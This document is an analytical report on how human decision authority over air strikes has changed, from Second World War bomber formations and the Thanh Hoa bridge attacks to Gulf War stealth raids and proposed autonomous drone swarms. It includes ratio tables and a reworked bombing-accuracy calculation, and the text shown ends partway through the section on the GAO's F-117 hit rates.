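# Human command of strike aircraft, from bomber formations to autonomous drone swarms

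## What a strike mission is and the ways people control it

An air strike is an attack by aircraft on something on the ground or at sea, such as a bridge, a radar or a column of vehicles. The number of aircraft and people needed for a strike has changed a great deal since the Second World War. Every strike aircraft once carried a crew, but pilots on the ground now fly many armed drones by remote control. Companies in several countries are building software that would let a group of drones divide the work of an attack among themselves under one person's command. How large a change that would be depends on what the person would still decide, so this section starts with the decisions that a strike already involves.

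### The decisions in one strike

A sortie is one flight by one aircraft, so ten aircraft that fly once make ten sorties, as do five that fly twice. An aimpoint is the exact spot a weapon is meant to hit. A single target can contain several aimpoints; an airfield, for example, can have them on the runway, the fuel store and each aircraft shelter. A strike package is a group of aircraft with different jobs (bombing, jamming enemy radar, escorting the bombers) that planners send against a target together.

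The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* is a detailed public account of how an air force turns an objective into a strike. If a joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services' forces in a campaign, wants to cut the enemy's supplies, analysts might propose a rail bridge. They first examine the bridge's role in the whole rail system. Intelligence agencies check the evidence, and planners and lawyers check that an attack would comply with the law of war. A no-strike list rules out hospitals, religious sites and similar places. Other places go on a list of restricted targets, which the Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines as valid targets with specific limits on what forces may do to them. A commander might forbid a daytime attack, for example. The remaining candidates form a ranked list for the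 joint force commander to approve. The list usually holds more targets than the available aircraft can attack, so planners draw a "cut line" across it.

Specialists then work out how many weapons of which type would produce the desired damage, and where to aim them. Their figures are averages over many hypothetical repetitions of the attack, so they do not predict what any one bomb will do. They also leave out whether the aircraft will survive to drop it. Other planners turn the result into sorties, group the sorties into packages and write everything into an air tasking order, which normally covers 24 hours of flying. Work on each order begins three or four days ahead, so a headquarters usually has about five at different stages. Much of the human judgment in a planned strike therefore happens in an office days before take-off.

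On the way to the target, people much closer to the strike hold authority. The mission commander has authority over a whole mission and sets its tasks and limits, but need not steer any aircraft. The U.S. Air Force describes this officer as the final decision-maker before execution. Headquarters can still redirect aircraft in flight if the weather turns or priorities change. But once the joint force commander has approved a planned mission, the authority to attack normally passes down to whoever operates the weapon system, within the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when force is allowed).

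Targets that turn up too late to be included in the order go through a shorter sequence of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A sensor detects something, and other sensors confirm what and where it is and keep it in view. Officers choose a weapon, check the restrictions and obtain approval, which can take longer than any other step. The order to attack then goes to the crew or to the operator, the person who controls or supervises one or more uncrewed aircraft during a mission. The U.S. Air Force wants that order to come from whichever command post has the best information and a direct link to the operator, but a crew may need clearance from a controller on the ground or in another aircraft, and for politically sensitive targets the authority may sit above the joint force commander.

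An attack can be called off during the six steps, but none of them is specifically for doing so. Staff are supposed to keep checking that a target is still valid until the attack happens or someone removes the target from the list. If the sensors lose the target, staff may have to fix its position again. Stopping an attack depends on someone noticing in time that a fact behind its approval has changed.

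After a strike, analysts compare the damage with the intended effect and advise the commander on whether to attack again. A second attack adds sorties against the same aimpoints, which is one reason counts of aircraft per target need careful reading.

Different people choose the bridge, the aimpoints, the aircraft and the moment of release, so there is no single point at which "a human decides to strike". A proposal to put one person in command of a swarm could leave most of these decisions with the same people or move several of them into software.

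### Three ratios

Three ratios make strikes from different decades comparable. Aircraft per aimpoint measures how much flying it takes to attack one spot. People per aircraft measures how many staff each aircraft has. Aimpoints per person who decides measures how many attacks depend on one individual's judgment. The person who decides is the last one with the authority to permit or stop a given attack.

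Better technology need not lower the first two and raise the third, as an invented example shows. A depot has twelve aimpoints and can be attacked in three ways. In the first attack, six bombers fly with two crew members each, and one member of each crew decides on release for two aimpoints. In the second, planners send 24 small drones, two per aimpoint because they expect losses, and each drone has its own pilot and technician. In the third, the same 24 drones divide the aimpoints among themselves, while one mission commander approves all twelve attacks and five colleagues look after the drones.

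| Invented case | Aircraft per aimpoint | People per aircraft | Aimpoints per person who decides | People in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six two-seat bombers | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 24 separately piloted drones | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 48 |
| 24 drones in a swarm | 2 | 0.25 | 12 | 6 |

Between the bombers and the swarm, aircraft per aimpoint rises fourfold and people per aircraft falls to an eighth, so people per aimpoint, the product of the two, halves. Replacing a few expensive aircraft with many cheap ones saves staff only if people per aircraft falls by a larger factor than aircraft per aimpoint rises, and in the middle row people per aircraft does not fall at all. The third ratio, aimpoints per person who decides, is partly a matter of choice. If two more officers joined the mission commander and each of the three approved four aimpoints, this ratio would drop from twelve to four, while people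 per aircraft would rise only from 0.25 to 0.33.

The second ratio also depends heavily on whom one counts. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, from 2026, reports that even the smallest drones need up to six people for control and maintenance, unless they follow a programmed path. It is harder to decide whether to include analysts far from the front. A count of pilots would omit them, but Major General Margaret Woodward, who commanded US air forces in Africa during the 2011 operation over Libya, credited a targeting centre outside her headquarters with about three-quarters of the targets, in remarks that the U.S. Air Force reprints in its doctrine.

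Junker's *Autonomy PSC Roadmap Brief* (2011), prepared for the Pentagon's science officials, distinguishes the people needed to make a machine work from the people the machine serves. Ideally, there would be nobody in the first group. For the second, Junker wanted to reduce human control to defining the mission. Cutting either technicians or decision-makers lowers the number of people per aircraft, but only cutting decision-makers changes who is responsible for what.

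### What the person decides and what the machine does

A mode of control defines what the human decides and what the machine does. Most control falls into four modes. A person can steer by hand while watching the camera picture, which occupies one person per aircraft. A person can set route points and leave the flying to an autopilot. A person can assign a task, such as "watch this bridge", and let software work out the flight. Or a person can set a goal, such as "keep trains off this line until morning", and let software work out the tasks.

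The move from assigning tasks to setting goals matters most for a strike. A person who assigns an attack on a particular aimpoint has chosen that aimpoint, while a person who sets a goal may not know the aimpoints yet. It may then be possible to work out the third ratio only afterwards.

*Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes a similar range for whole groups of aircraft. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, imagines commanders who write a detailed plan and let the swarm adapt it, or who give a broad task like "find enemy targets". They might also adjust only the individual machines' preferences, for example by making targets "attractive" and threats "repellent" on a digital map. In *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, an interview in Army AL&T, he says he wants people to think about the mission while robots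 carry out discrete tasks. One-to-many control, in which one person supervises several uncrewed aircraft at once, becomes possible only as people stop steering each one. The largest number of vehicles that one person can keep usefully employed is called fan-out, and it has its own research literature.

Any mode of control can be combined with either of two arrangements for approving the use of weapons. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system can engage without approval while a person watches and can stop it. For example, a commander could set a very broad goal and still insist on approving every weapon release.

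The US Defense Department combined some of these ideas into one scale in its *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036*:

- **Level 1, human operated.** A person makes all the decisions.
- **Level 2, human delegated.** The vehicle performs functions such as engine control by itself, but only when a person switches them on.
- **Level 3, human supervised.** After a person gives top-level permission, the system can start actions in response to what it senses, provided they fall within its current task.
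- **Level 4, fully autonomous.** The system receives goals and turns them into tasks without human interaction. A person could still step in or change the goals, possibly after a significant delay.

According to the department, armed uncrewed systems at the time used lethal force only at level 1, while some defensive weapons on crewed ships and at bases had offered level 3 modes for decades. The department expected people to keep control over the choice of individual targets for "the foreseeable future". The levels make most sense when applied to one function at a time, because a drone that navigates at level 3 and fires at level 1 has no single level. Calling an aircraft "autonomous" therefore leaves unclear which functions, such as firing, the word covers. CNA (2017), a US defence research organisation, found that the meaning of "autonomy" was unsettled.

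The scale also describes one system and its supervisor, whereas the machines in a swarm interact with one another. The *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* treats this separately as "collaborative autonomy" and foresees people making decisions for a team of vehicles instead of controlling each one. It also warns that software that is very good at one kind of problem can fail badly in a situation its programmers did not anticipate, because it cannot reconsider what the commander wanted. A later edition made a similar forecast. According to Route Fifty's *DOD's roadmap to integrated unmanned systems* (2018), it expected machines to progress from helping with single tasks to serving as "robotic wingmen" beside piloted aircraft, and eventually to forming swarms that support troops with intelligence or strikes.

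### What makes a group of drones a swarm

In this report, a swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that exchange information and divide tasks among themselves. The United Nations' disarmament research institute found no agreed definition (UNIDIR, 2020), but it distinguished a swarm, whose members must collaborate on a task, from a mere collection of autonomous robots. To collaborate, the members need some way to pass information, either by radio or by observing one another.

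An attack with many drones is not a swarm if each drone has its own pilot. In March 2026 Russian military commentators described Ukrainian attacks with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, but The Straits Times reported only that swarms may have played a role.

A preprogrammed salvo is easier to mistake for a swarm. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, in service for more than twenty years, can attack in salvoes in which the first missile takes the highest-priority target, the second takes the next, and so on. The Straits Times places this at the simplest end of swarming, but it doesn't meet the definition used here, because a fixed order can keep two missiles off the same tank without any messages between them. Russia's V2U attack drone is harder to classify. Each drone's wing colour marks its place in the queue, and a drone that sees the one ahead miss takes over its target. The drones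 therefore exchange information by observation, but this method is fragile because a drone that loses sight of its predecessor may jump the queue and take its followers with it.

A practical way to tell a swarm from other groups of drones or missiles is to see what happens when one drops out. If drones are piloted separately, a person has to notice the loss and send another. In a simple salvo, nothing reassigns the lost weapon's target. In a swarm, another member takes over the target. The head of the American company Auterion claims that its Nemyx software does this.

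The word "swarm" also has an older military meaning. Burdick (2016), in *Instantly Basing Locust Swarms*, takes it from the RAND theorists John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, who use "swarming" to mean repeated, coordinated attacks that converge from all directions. Burdick's leading example is the Royal Air Force in the Battle of Britain, which had a pilot in every fighter. Drones that coordinate themselves might attack in single file, which would not be swarming in Arquilla and Ronfeldt's sense.

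### Four ways to coordinate a swarm

If the aircraft divide the tasks, something has to determine how. Scharre sets out four models, running from the most centralised to the least.

Under central control, every aircraft reports to one planner, which assigns its task. Under hierarchical control, "squad" leaders direct small groups and answer to controllers above them. Under consensus, the aircraft communicate with one another and assign tasks by voting or by auction. In a simple auction, each drone might announce its distance from an aimpoint, and the nearest would take it. Under emergent coordination, each aircraft follows simple rules and no one assigns tasks. It reacts to its neighbours, as starlings do in a flock, or to changes that others have made in the surroundings, as termites do when they build.

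The central model, in which a single planner hands out all the tasks, only loosely fits the definition of a swarm. UNIDIR describes swarm software as running separately on each robot, which is hard to reconcile with a single planner unless the planner counts as a member of the swarm. Scharre includes the central model, which is reasonable in a comparison of ways to command a large group. However, an impressive demonstration under central control is weak evidence about aircraft that have to organise themselves.

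Speed can mean how soon a group reaches a good plan or how quickly it reacts to a surprise. A central or hierarchical planner may reach a good overall plan sooner because it can compare all the options together, while a fully decentralised group may need many rounds to converge. The decentralised group reacts faster to a surprise because the aircraft that meets it need not wait for instructions. Scharre describes hierarchy both as a planner that needs a lot of data and as a way to move decisions closer to the fighting. Which description fits will depend on how much freedom the squad leaders have.

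The methods fall in much the same order by how much communication they need. Central and hierarchical planning need the most, because data must travel up and instructions must travel back. Consensus can work over low-bandwidth links between the aircraft. Emergent coordination can work without direct messages, so jamming the radio does not break it, and it has no central controller through which an enemy could disable or take over the whole swarm at once. But nobody, including the commander, can be sure in advance which aircraft will do what.

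Scharre expects the best choice to depend on how much the commander knows beforehand, how fast conditions change, how reliable the links are, and how much harm a poor solution would do. A good swarm might switch between models, using bandwidth while it is available and falling back on local decisions when it isn't. It might also use different models at different levels, with emergent coordination among neighbouring aircraft, a central planner above them and a human making the strategic decisions. He also suggests ways to divide the human work among several people. He bases all of this on analogies with ants, a strategy game and the scattered paratroopers of Normandy, and offers no measurements of how much speed or predictability a real group of aircraft would gain or lose.

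A human in the loop needs a working link at the moment of each attack, but emergent coordination is most attractive when there is no such link. A commander who expects jamming can approve particular aimpoints before launch, which gives up some of the swarm's freedom to adapt, or can let the aircraft choose after contact is lost. In the second case, the outcome would depend heavily on the composition rule, which combines the readings of the swarm's members into one action, because no person could overrule the result.

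## Bombing records, 1942 to 1972: from massed formations to the first guided bombs

Sending many aircraft against one target under one person's direction is an old practice. Air forces did it in the Second World War because bombs were so inaccurate that only large numbers gave a reasonable chance of a hit. Records of those raids and of the Vietnam War can be used to estimate how many aircraft and people were needed for each aimpoint, but some famous figures drawn from them are less certain than they appear.

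### How close the bombs fell

Before the war, American and British air doctrine favoured specific industrial and military targets. In *Winged Defence*, an essay defending air power against its critics, Meilinger points out that both countries' manuals listed railways, power stations, refineries and factories, not city populations. He blames bad weather, strong defences and the limits of aircraft and bombsights for the wartime departure from that doctrine.

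The U.S. Army Air Forces' *Bombing Accuracy*, an annex to a 1942 war plan, shows how planners used expected bombing error to estimate how many bombs a target needed. In the first few American raids on occupied Europe, average errors ranged from 390 to 2,890 feet. The planners assumed a long-run average of 1,000 feet, about one and a half times the error in target practice. For each target they picked the part to destroy, measured it, and calculated how many bombs would give a 90% chance of the hits they wanted. For a power station at Goldenberg in Germany, they calculated that they needed 1,728 bombs. They expected 264 to hit a building and only 19 to hit the turbine house. They then added 15% to cover aircraft that would be shot down or fail to find the target.

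Their estimate of 1,000 feet was too optimistic. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), whose staff inspected bombed plants and collected records in Germany, found that only about 20% of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. The figure reached 70% in February 1945, the best month. The air power historian Hallion writes in *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare* that only 7% of the Eighth Air Force's bombs fell within 1,000 feet in the autumn of 1944. He also describes a raid by 47 B-29s on the Yawata steelworks in Japan, in which one of the 376 bombs hit the target area, 3,700 feet from the aiming point.

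The survey team blamed cloud, haze, smoke screens, brief training, and anti-aircraft fire that rushed crews. Enemy fighters forced the bombers into tight defensive formations, so the bombs fell in wide patterns, only part of which could land on a small target.

### Where the figure of 9,070 bombs comes from

The best-known comparison of bombing accuracy across wars estimates how many unguided 2,000-pound bombs an air force needed to drop from medium altitude for a 90% chance of hitting a building 60 feet by 100 feet. The number was supposedly 9,070 in the Second World War, 1,100 in Korea and 176 in Vietnam. Hallion prints these figures and, in an endnote, traces them to a chart that US Air Force headquarters produced in autumn 1990. He got the chart from John Warden and David Deptula, two officers who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq. The figures were therefore calculated after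 these wars, and no wartime raid matches them.

The calculation is easy to repeat. Suppose that bombs scatter around the aimpoint in a bell-shaped pattern that is the same in every direction. The chance that one bomb lands within a distance R of the aimpoint is then

p = 1 − exp(−0.693 (R/CEP)²).

The constant 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, which makes p exactly one half when R equals the circular error probable (CEP). If each bomb's error is independent of the others, the chance that all N bombs miss is

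(1 − p)^N = exp(−0.693 N (R/CEP)²).

A 90% chance of at least one hit means a 10% chance that all miss. Setting the expression to 0.1 and solving gives

N = 3.32 (CEP/R)².

The number of bombs needed grows with the square of the CEP, so halving the CEP cuts the number to a quarter. A circle with the same area as the building has a radius of 43.7 feet. The table applies the formula to the CEPs in the chart and to those calculated from the wartime accuracy figures.

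| Basis | CEP in feet | Bombs by the formula | Bombs in the 1990 chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Army Air Forces, 1942 plan | 1,000 | 1,700 | |
| Eighth Air Force, autumn 1944 (7% within 1,000 feet) | 3,090 | 17,000 | |
| United States Strategic Bombing Survey, overall (20%) | 1,760 | 5,400 | |
| The same survey, February 1945 (70%) | 760 | 1,000 | |
| Chart, Second World War | 3,300 | 19,000 | 9,070 |
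| Chart, Korea | 1,000 | 1,700 | 1,100 |
| Chart, Vietnam | 400 | 280 | 176 |

For the Second World War, the formula gives about twice as many bombs as the chart. With a CEP of 3,300 feet, 9,070 bombs would have only a 67% chance of hitting the building.

The most likely explanation for part of the gap is that the chart's maker counted near misses. The figures for Korea and Vietnam both fit a target radius of 55 feet, which is roughly the result of counting every bomb that lands within ten feet of the walls. That allowance is modest, since Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the lethal radius of a much smaller 500-pound bomb at 60 to 90 feet. But the same allowance would give about 12,000 bombs for the Second World War. Getting down to 9,070 would require an allowance of 17 feet for that war alone, or a CEP of about 2,870 feet.

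Other assumptions could also have lowered the number. If 3,300 feet was the average error and not the median, the true CEP would be about 3,100 feet and the formula would give roughly 17,000. The bombs may also not have fallen in a bell-shaped pattern. Some crews bombed the wrong place, and a median that includes their bombs understates how tightly the rest fell. But this would explain the whole gap only if about 46% of the bombs fell miles away and the rest had a CEP of about 1,700 feet. Hallion gives the results without the calculations, so it isn't possible to tell which assumptions the chart's makers used.

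The choice of CEP matters even more than these refinements. The wartime accuracy figures in the table imply a requirement of anywhere from 1,000 to 17,000 bombs, depending on the month. For Vietnam, *The Emergence of Smart Bombs* (Correll, 2010) gives an average CEP of 420 feet at the start of the war, close to the chart, but *First Laser Bombs Bust the Dragon's Jaw* (Coonts and Tillman) gives about 750 feet in combat around 1965. At 750 feet, the formula requires about 980 bombs instead of 280. Accuracy clearly improved between World War II and Vietnam, but the exact ratio of 9,070 to 176 deserves little weight.

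The number of bombs needed also depends on how many hits are necessary. Wartime scientists built a cardboard-disc calculator for such problems. The instructions in the *NDRC Small Target Bombing Probabilities Calculator* (2024) include an example in which 1% of bombs hit the target. At that rate, 200 bombs give an 87% chance of at least one hit, but an 80% chance of at least two hits requires nearly 300 bombs.

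Comparisons that ignore such differences can mislead. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New With Smart Weapons* compares 648 bombs in 1944 with 176 in Vietnam for "similar targets". The 648 figure comes from a different calculation, also reported by Hallion, of the bombs needed for a 96% chance of two hits within a German power plant measuring 400 by 500 feet. That plant covers 33 times the area of the small building used for the Vietnam figure.

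### From bombs to sorties and crew

Converting a number of bombs into a number of sorties requires an assumption about how many bombs each aircraft carried. Hallion calculated the number of aircraft himself, and his results of 3,024 sorties in the Second World War, 550 in Korea and 44 in Vietnam imply loads of three, two and four bombs per aircraft, respectively. However, Mets (2001), in *The Long Search for a Surgical Strike*, says that a B-17, the standard American heavy bomber, could hold no more than two 2,000-pound bombs and usually carried eight 500-pound bombs to Germany.

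If each B-17 carried two bombs, dropping 9,070 bombs would take 4,535 sorties. With ten men to a crew, that is about 45,000 crew places, compared with 30,000 on Hallion's count. An RAF article gives 4,500 aircraft and 9,000 tons for 1945, which looks like the same calculation with the smaller load. If the formula's figure of 19,000 bombs is right, the attack would take 9,500 sorties and 95,000 crew places. If 500-pound bombs were good enough, 9,070 of them would take only 1,134 sorties and about 11,000 crew places, although each hit would do much less damage. No small building was ever attacked on anything close to these scales. The RAF's first "thousand plane" raid, in May 1942, targeted the whole city of Cologne.

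In Vietnam, 44 sorties by two-seat F-4 Phantoms would take 88 crew members. Even with generous allowances for error, aircraft per aimpoint fell at least 20-fold and crew per aimpoint more than 100-fold before guided bombs contributed to the decline.

Crew are only a small part of the people involved. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey counted a peak of about 28,000 Allied combat aircraft in the European war and 1.3 million people in the combat commands, or about 46 people per aircraft. It also counted 2.68 million fighter sorties and 1.44 million bomber sorties. This doesn't mean that every bomber had two escorts, because many of the fighters were patrolling or attacking targets of their own. But the famous figures include only bombers, so they leave out the fighters that did escort them to the target.

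### Who aimed the bombs

Analysts on the ground chose many of the aimpoints. The CIA's *Beginnings of Air Targeting* describes how British and American air staffs initially kept intelligence and operations strictly apart during the war. In Britain, the Air Ministry's intelligence and bomber operations staffs both had little influence over RAF Bomber Command's choice of targets. Precision bombing required intelligence and operations to work together, and the Enemy Objectives Unit, a small group of American analysts in London, helped connect them. Its staff wrote reports on where in a plant the bombs should fall.

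In American daylight formations, the decision of when to drop bombs passed to even fewer people. At first each bombardier aimed for himself, but in a tight formation an aircraft that turned to correct its aim could hit its neighbours. During 1943 bombing on the leader became the normal method. The lead bombardier worked the bombsight, and the others released when they saw the leader's bombs fall or a smoke marker. Some crews eventually flew without a trained bombardier and had a gunner work the release switch.

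A formation of 18 B-17s with eight bombs each could drop 144 bombs on one person's aim. The other crews still had to keep their place, fight off attackers and decide whether a damaged aircraft could go on. They could fail to release their bombs or hold them back, but they didn't choose the aimpoint or when to release. If the leader was shot down, a deputy took over. In Scharre's terms, the formation was under central control, with a single instruction and no division of tasks, so it was not a swarm.

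Bombing on the leader put the best bombardier in charge of the aim, but it also made the other aircraft repeat his errors. If he aimed 2,000 feet to one side, the whole pattern moved with him, and the other 17 aircraft did little to make up for his mistake. The formula above assumes that each bomb misses independently, so it underestimates the number of bombs needed for a 90% chance of a hit. According to WW2 Weapons' *Bombing accuracy*, a compilation that gives no source for its figures, formations three aircraft wide were also 45% more accurate than those nine aircraft wide.

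RAF Bomber Command mostly flew at night and in a loose stream, so its crews could not follow a leader by sight. From January 1943, specialist Pathfinder crews used new radio and radar aids to drop coloured marker bombs, and the other crews aimed at these. The markers often fell in the wrong place, or fires and smoke hid them. The RAF therefore used a master bomber, an experienced pilot who circled the target during the raid and told the other crews by radio which markers to bomb and which to ignore. Group Captain John Searby directed almost 600 bombers this way at the German rocket research station at Peenemünde in August 1943.

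Each British crew's own bomb aimer decided when to release, so the master bomber had less control than an American lead bombardier. He could move the aiming point but could not make crews follow it. Many crews released slightly early to get away from the guns, so the bombing tended to creep back along their approach route. In attacks on whole city districts, a person in each aircraft released the bombs, but nobody had chosen which buildings they would hit.

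### Targets chosen in Washington

In Vietnam, the choice of targets moved much further up the chain of command. During Rolling Thunder, the sustained American bombing of North Vietnam that began in March 1965, military staffs proposed targets and President Lyndon Johnson and a few advisers approved them, often at a Tuesday lunch in the White House. In the early months, officials in Washington also often set the dates and the number of sorties. Johnson wanted to pressure North Vietnam without drawing China or the Soviet Union into the war.

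According to the U.S. Air Force's monograph *The Tale of Two Bridges*, which the blog Ninjapundit (2013) reproduces, crews could at first attack the railways only south of the 20th parallel. Fighter-bombers also had to attack the most dangerous targets because of political reservations about using heavy bombers. *Gradualism on Trial*, an official history from the U.S. Department of Defense, gives the ban on making full use of the B-52 as one reason the Air Force looked for more precise bombs for its fighters.

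Politicians in Washington might choose a fixed target such as a bridge, but pilots chose moving targets themselves because there was no time to wait for approval. On "armed reconnaissance" missions, which commanders in the region ran from day to day, pilots searched for moving trucks and trains and attacked what they found.

### The Thanh Hoa bridge

One of the approved targets was a railway and road bridge at Thanh Hoa, about 70 miles south of Hanoi. Correll describes it as 540 feet long, with a 16-foot-thick concrete pier in the middle and ends anchored in the hills. The Air Force monograph recounts in detail the first four attacks, all in 1965.

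| Date | Aircraft sent to bomb the bridge | Weapons | US aircraft lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 31 F-105s | 120 bombs, 32 missiles | 2 | One road lane closed |
| 4 April | 48 F-105s | 8 bombs per aircraft | 3 | Eastern span sagging |
| 7 May | 28 F-105s | 750-pound bombs | 1 | Closed for repairs |
| 30 May | 4 F-105s | 32 bombs | None reported | Closed for repairs |

Counting only the bombers would understate the size of the first attack. Of its 79 aircraft, 31 were sent to hit the bridge and 22 to attack anti-aircraft guns. The rest watched the weather, guarded against enemy fighters, stood by to protect rescues, took photographs or refuelled other aircraft in the air. The planners chose two aimpoints, one at each end of the bridge, so the attack used about 16 aircraft per aimpoint counting only those sent to hit the bridge, or about 40 counting all of them. It took about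 110 aircrew, because most of the aircraft had one seat but each of the ten tankers carried four people.

Lieutenant Colonel Robinson Risner planned and led the first two attacks. On the second day he stayed high above the bridge to judge each strike and redirect those that followed, much like a master bomber. Unlike the crews of an American bomber formation in 1943, each F-105 pilot aimed his own bombs. The pilots left short gaps between attacks to see where the previous bombs had landed and correct for the wind. On the first day a strong wind had blown several loads onto the far bank before the last flight adjusted its aim.

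The monograph credits the second attack with more than 300 hits, but that figure probably includes bombs that only landed near the bridge. Enemy fighters shot down two of the 48 F-105s before they reached the bridge, so at most 368 bombs can have fallen near it. More than 300 hits would mean that over 80% of those bombs struck a deck 56 feet wide. At a CEP of 400 feet, about 14 would hit. Coonts and Tillman put the F-105's rate of direct hits during Rolling Thunder at 5.5%, which would mean about 20.

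Crews had overestimated their results before. In 1941 a British study compared crews' claims with photographs taken from their aircraft and concluded that only about a third of the crews who said they had reached the target had done so. Later copying adds more errors. *Hoa Bridge*, a history of the bridge, gives 1,200 bombs for the first attack, ten times the monograph's number.

The North Vietnamese repaired the bridge after every attack. In November 1965 the U.S. Navy took over the area, and its A-4 Skyhawks alone flew about 208 sorties against the bridge. The totals for the whole campaign are uncertain. A June 1972 newspaper report, reproduced on the website The Battle of Kontum (1972), says that more than 1,000 fighter-bombers had attacked the bridge since 1965 and that 30 aircraft were lost. Coonts and Tillman put the losses at a dozen. The difference may depend on whether aircraft lost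 in the surrounding area are counted.

The Air Force returned in 1972 with laser-guided bombs. A crew member points a laser at the aimpoint, a sensor in the bomb's nose detects the reflected light, and fins steer the bomb towards it. According to Hallion, even the early versions had an average error of less than 20 feet. With a CEP of 20 feet, the formula gives a single bomb a 96% chance of hitting the 60 by 100 foot building if the guidance works and the crew can see the target.

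Accounts of the final attacks disagree. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *27 Apr 1972* says twelve F-4s, eight of them with laser-guided bombs, knocked the bridge off its western support on 27 April. Hallion credits four flights of F-4s on 13 May and mentions no losses, while the 1972 newspaper report describes an attack by 16 F-4s on 12 May. A flight normally has four aircraft, so these two accounts probably describe the same attack. Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of April 7* also places the bridge's destruction in May and credits both television-guided and laser-guided bombs. Navy aircraft attacked the bridge again later that year.

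Even by the highest figure for 1972 and the lowest for the earlier years, fewer than thirty sorties brought the bridge down after several hundred had failed. But the bombs differed in weight as well as guidance. The laser-guided bombs weighed 2,000 or 3,000 pounds, while the F-105s had dropped 750-pound bombs, which according to the monograph were too small for the job however well the pilots aimed. In March 1967 Navy pilots had hit the bridge with three television-guided Walleye bombs, which were accurate but lighter than the laser-guided bombs, and it stayed up. Political limits on the bombing were also looser in 1972.

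The Thanh Hoa bridge is famous because it was unusual. By mid-May 1965 American aircraft had attacked 27 bridges in North Vietnam and destroyed 26 of them with the same missiles and 750-pound bombs that failed at Thanh Hoa. Treating Thanh Hoa as typical of unguided bombing therefore greatly overstates how much guidance saved on an ordinary bridge.

Laser guidance also changed who controlled the bombs. Few aircraft carried the laser equipment in 1972, so one crew often held the beam on the aimpoint while others dropped their bombs. As in the formations of 1943, several aircraft depended on one person's aim, but this person could keep correcting it until the bombs hit. Darkness and bad weather still often made that impossible.

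## Strike records since 1991: guided bombs, stealth and the air operations centre

By 1972 a single laser-guided bomb could hit a bridge, but the aircraft that carried it still needed many others to support it. In the 1991 Gulf War, when a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, conventional bombers often flew with jammers, fighters and aircraft that attacked missile sites. The F-117 was meant to fly without most of this support. It was a single-seat stealth aircraft, whose design made it hard for radar to detect, and it carried two laser-guided bombs and the laser that steered them.

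### A package of 38 aircraft and a raid by 20

The Commission on Roles and Missions' *Future Bomber Force*, a staff draft from about 1995, compares two attacks made at about the same time in the war. In the conventional attack, four A-6s and four Tornadoes dropped bombs on three aimpoints. Another 30 aircraft supported them. Five EA-6Bs jammed radars, 17 F/A-18s and four F-4Gs suppressed missile sites, and four more F/A-18s guarded against enemy fighters. Elsewhere, 20 F-117s attacked 37 aimpoints in areas that the staff considered at least as well defended.

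The draft gives the number of aircraft but not the number of crew, so the crew figures below assume two people in each A-6, Tornado and F-4G, four in each EA-6B, and one in each F/A-18 and F-117.

| | Conventional package | F-117s |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft that dropped bombs | 8 | 20 |
| All aircraft | 38 | 20 |
| Crew | 65 | 20 |
| Aimpoints | 3 | 37 |
| Aircraft per aimpoint | 12.7 | 0.54 |
| Crew per aimpoint | 21.7 | 0.54 |

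If all the F/A-18s had been two-seat versions, the package would have carried 86 people. Neither column includes tankers.

For each aimpoint, the conventional package used about 23 times as many aircraft and 40 times as many crew as the F-117s. It used 2.7 bombers per aimpoint, about five times as many as the F-117s, and supporting aircraft made up the rest of the difference. Stealth mainly reduces the need for supporting aircraft. The reduction in bombers is probably due more to accurate bombs than to stealth, so conventional aircraft with laser-guided bombs could have achieved much of it.

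### The stealth multiplier

The commission's staff went on to compare all the attacks planned for the first 24 hours of the war. The plan assigned 1,202 conventional sorties to 127 "target attacks". It assigned 45 sorties, including three by EF-111 jamming aircraft, to 76 target attacks by F-117s. The staff divided one ratio by the other to get a "stealth multiplier":

(1,202 / 127) / (45 / 76) = 9.46 / 0.59 = 16.

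By this measure, one stealth sortie was worth about 16 conventional ones.

The arithmetic is right, but a "target attack" is a line on a plan. One line might represent a single F-117 dropping one bomb on one aimpoint, while another might represent a large package attacking an airfield with many. The staff acknowledged that F-117 targets generally had one aimpoint and other targets generally had more. They argued that a multiplier would remain if they counted aimpoints instead, but they didn't calculate it. If conventional attacks averaged k aimpoints and F-117 attacks averaged one, the multiplier would be 16/k. It would be four if conventional attacks averaged four aimpoints, and there would be no advantage if they averaged 16.

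The package of 38 aircraft in the draft's example also seems atypical, judging by the multiplier. It used 12.7 sorties per aimpoint, whereas conventional aircraft that day averaged about 9.5 per target attack, and therefore fewer than 9.5 per aimpoint.

Another problem is that the calculation counts almost all the supporting sorties against the conventional side, although an aircraft that destroys or jams a radar helps everyone who flies past it later. The two groups therefore had different jobs. Part of the conventional force was clearing the way for later attacks, and the calculation leaves out this benefit.

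The staff wrote the draft to help decide whether the United States should build more than 20 B-2s, its new stealth bombers. The Pentagon had recently concluded from its own study that more guided weapons were better value than 20 more B-2s, which the staff estimated would cost $22 billion to $30 billion over 18 years. The staff objected that none of the studies they had reviewed accounted for the stealth multiplier. They also noted that between September 1990 and January 1991 the number of stealth aircraft available to planners grew by 20%, while the number of targets assigned to those aircraft grew by 46%. But planners chose those assignments, so the increase in targets is better evidence of their confidence in the F-117 than of what it could destroy.

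### What the F-117s hit

The cover letter of *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, gives the F-117 a "bomb hit rate" of 41 to 60%. The report's analysis shows that this is the chance that a planned strike ended in a hit. F-117s dropped bombs on 1,702 of 2,271 planned strikes, or 75%, and bad weather caused most of the failures to drop. Between 55 and 80% of the bombs dropped hit their targets. Multiplying the two rates gives 41 to 60%.

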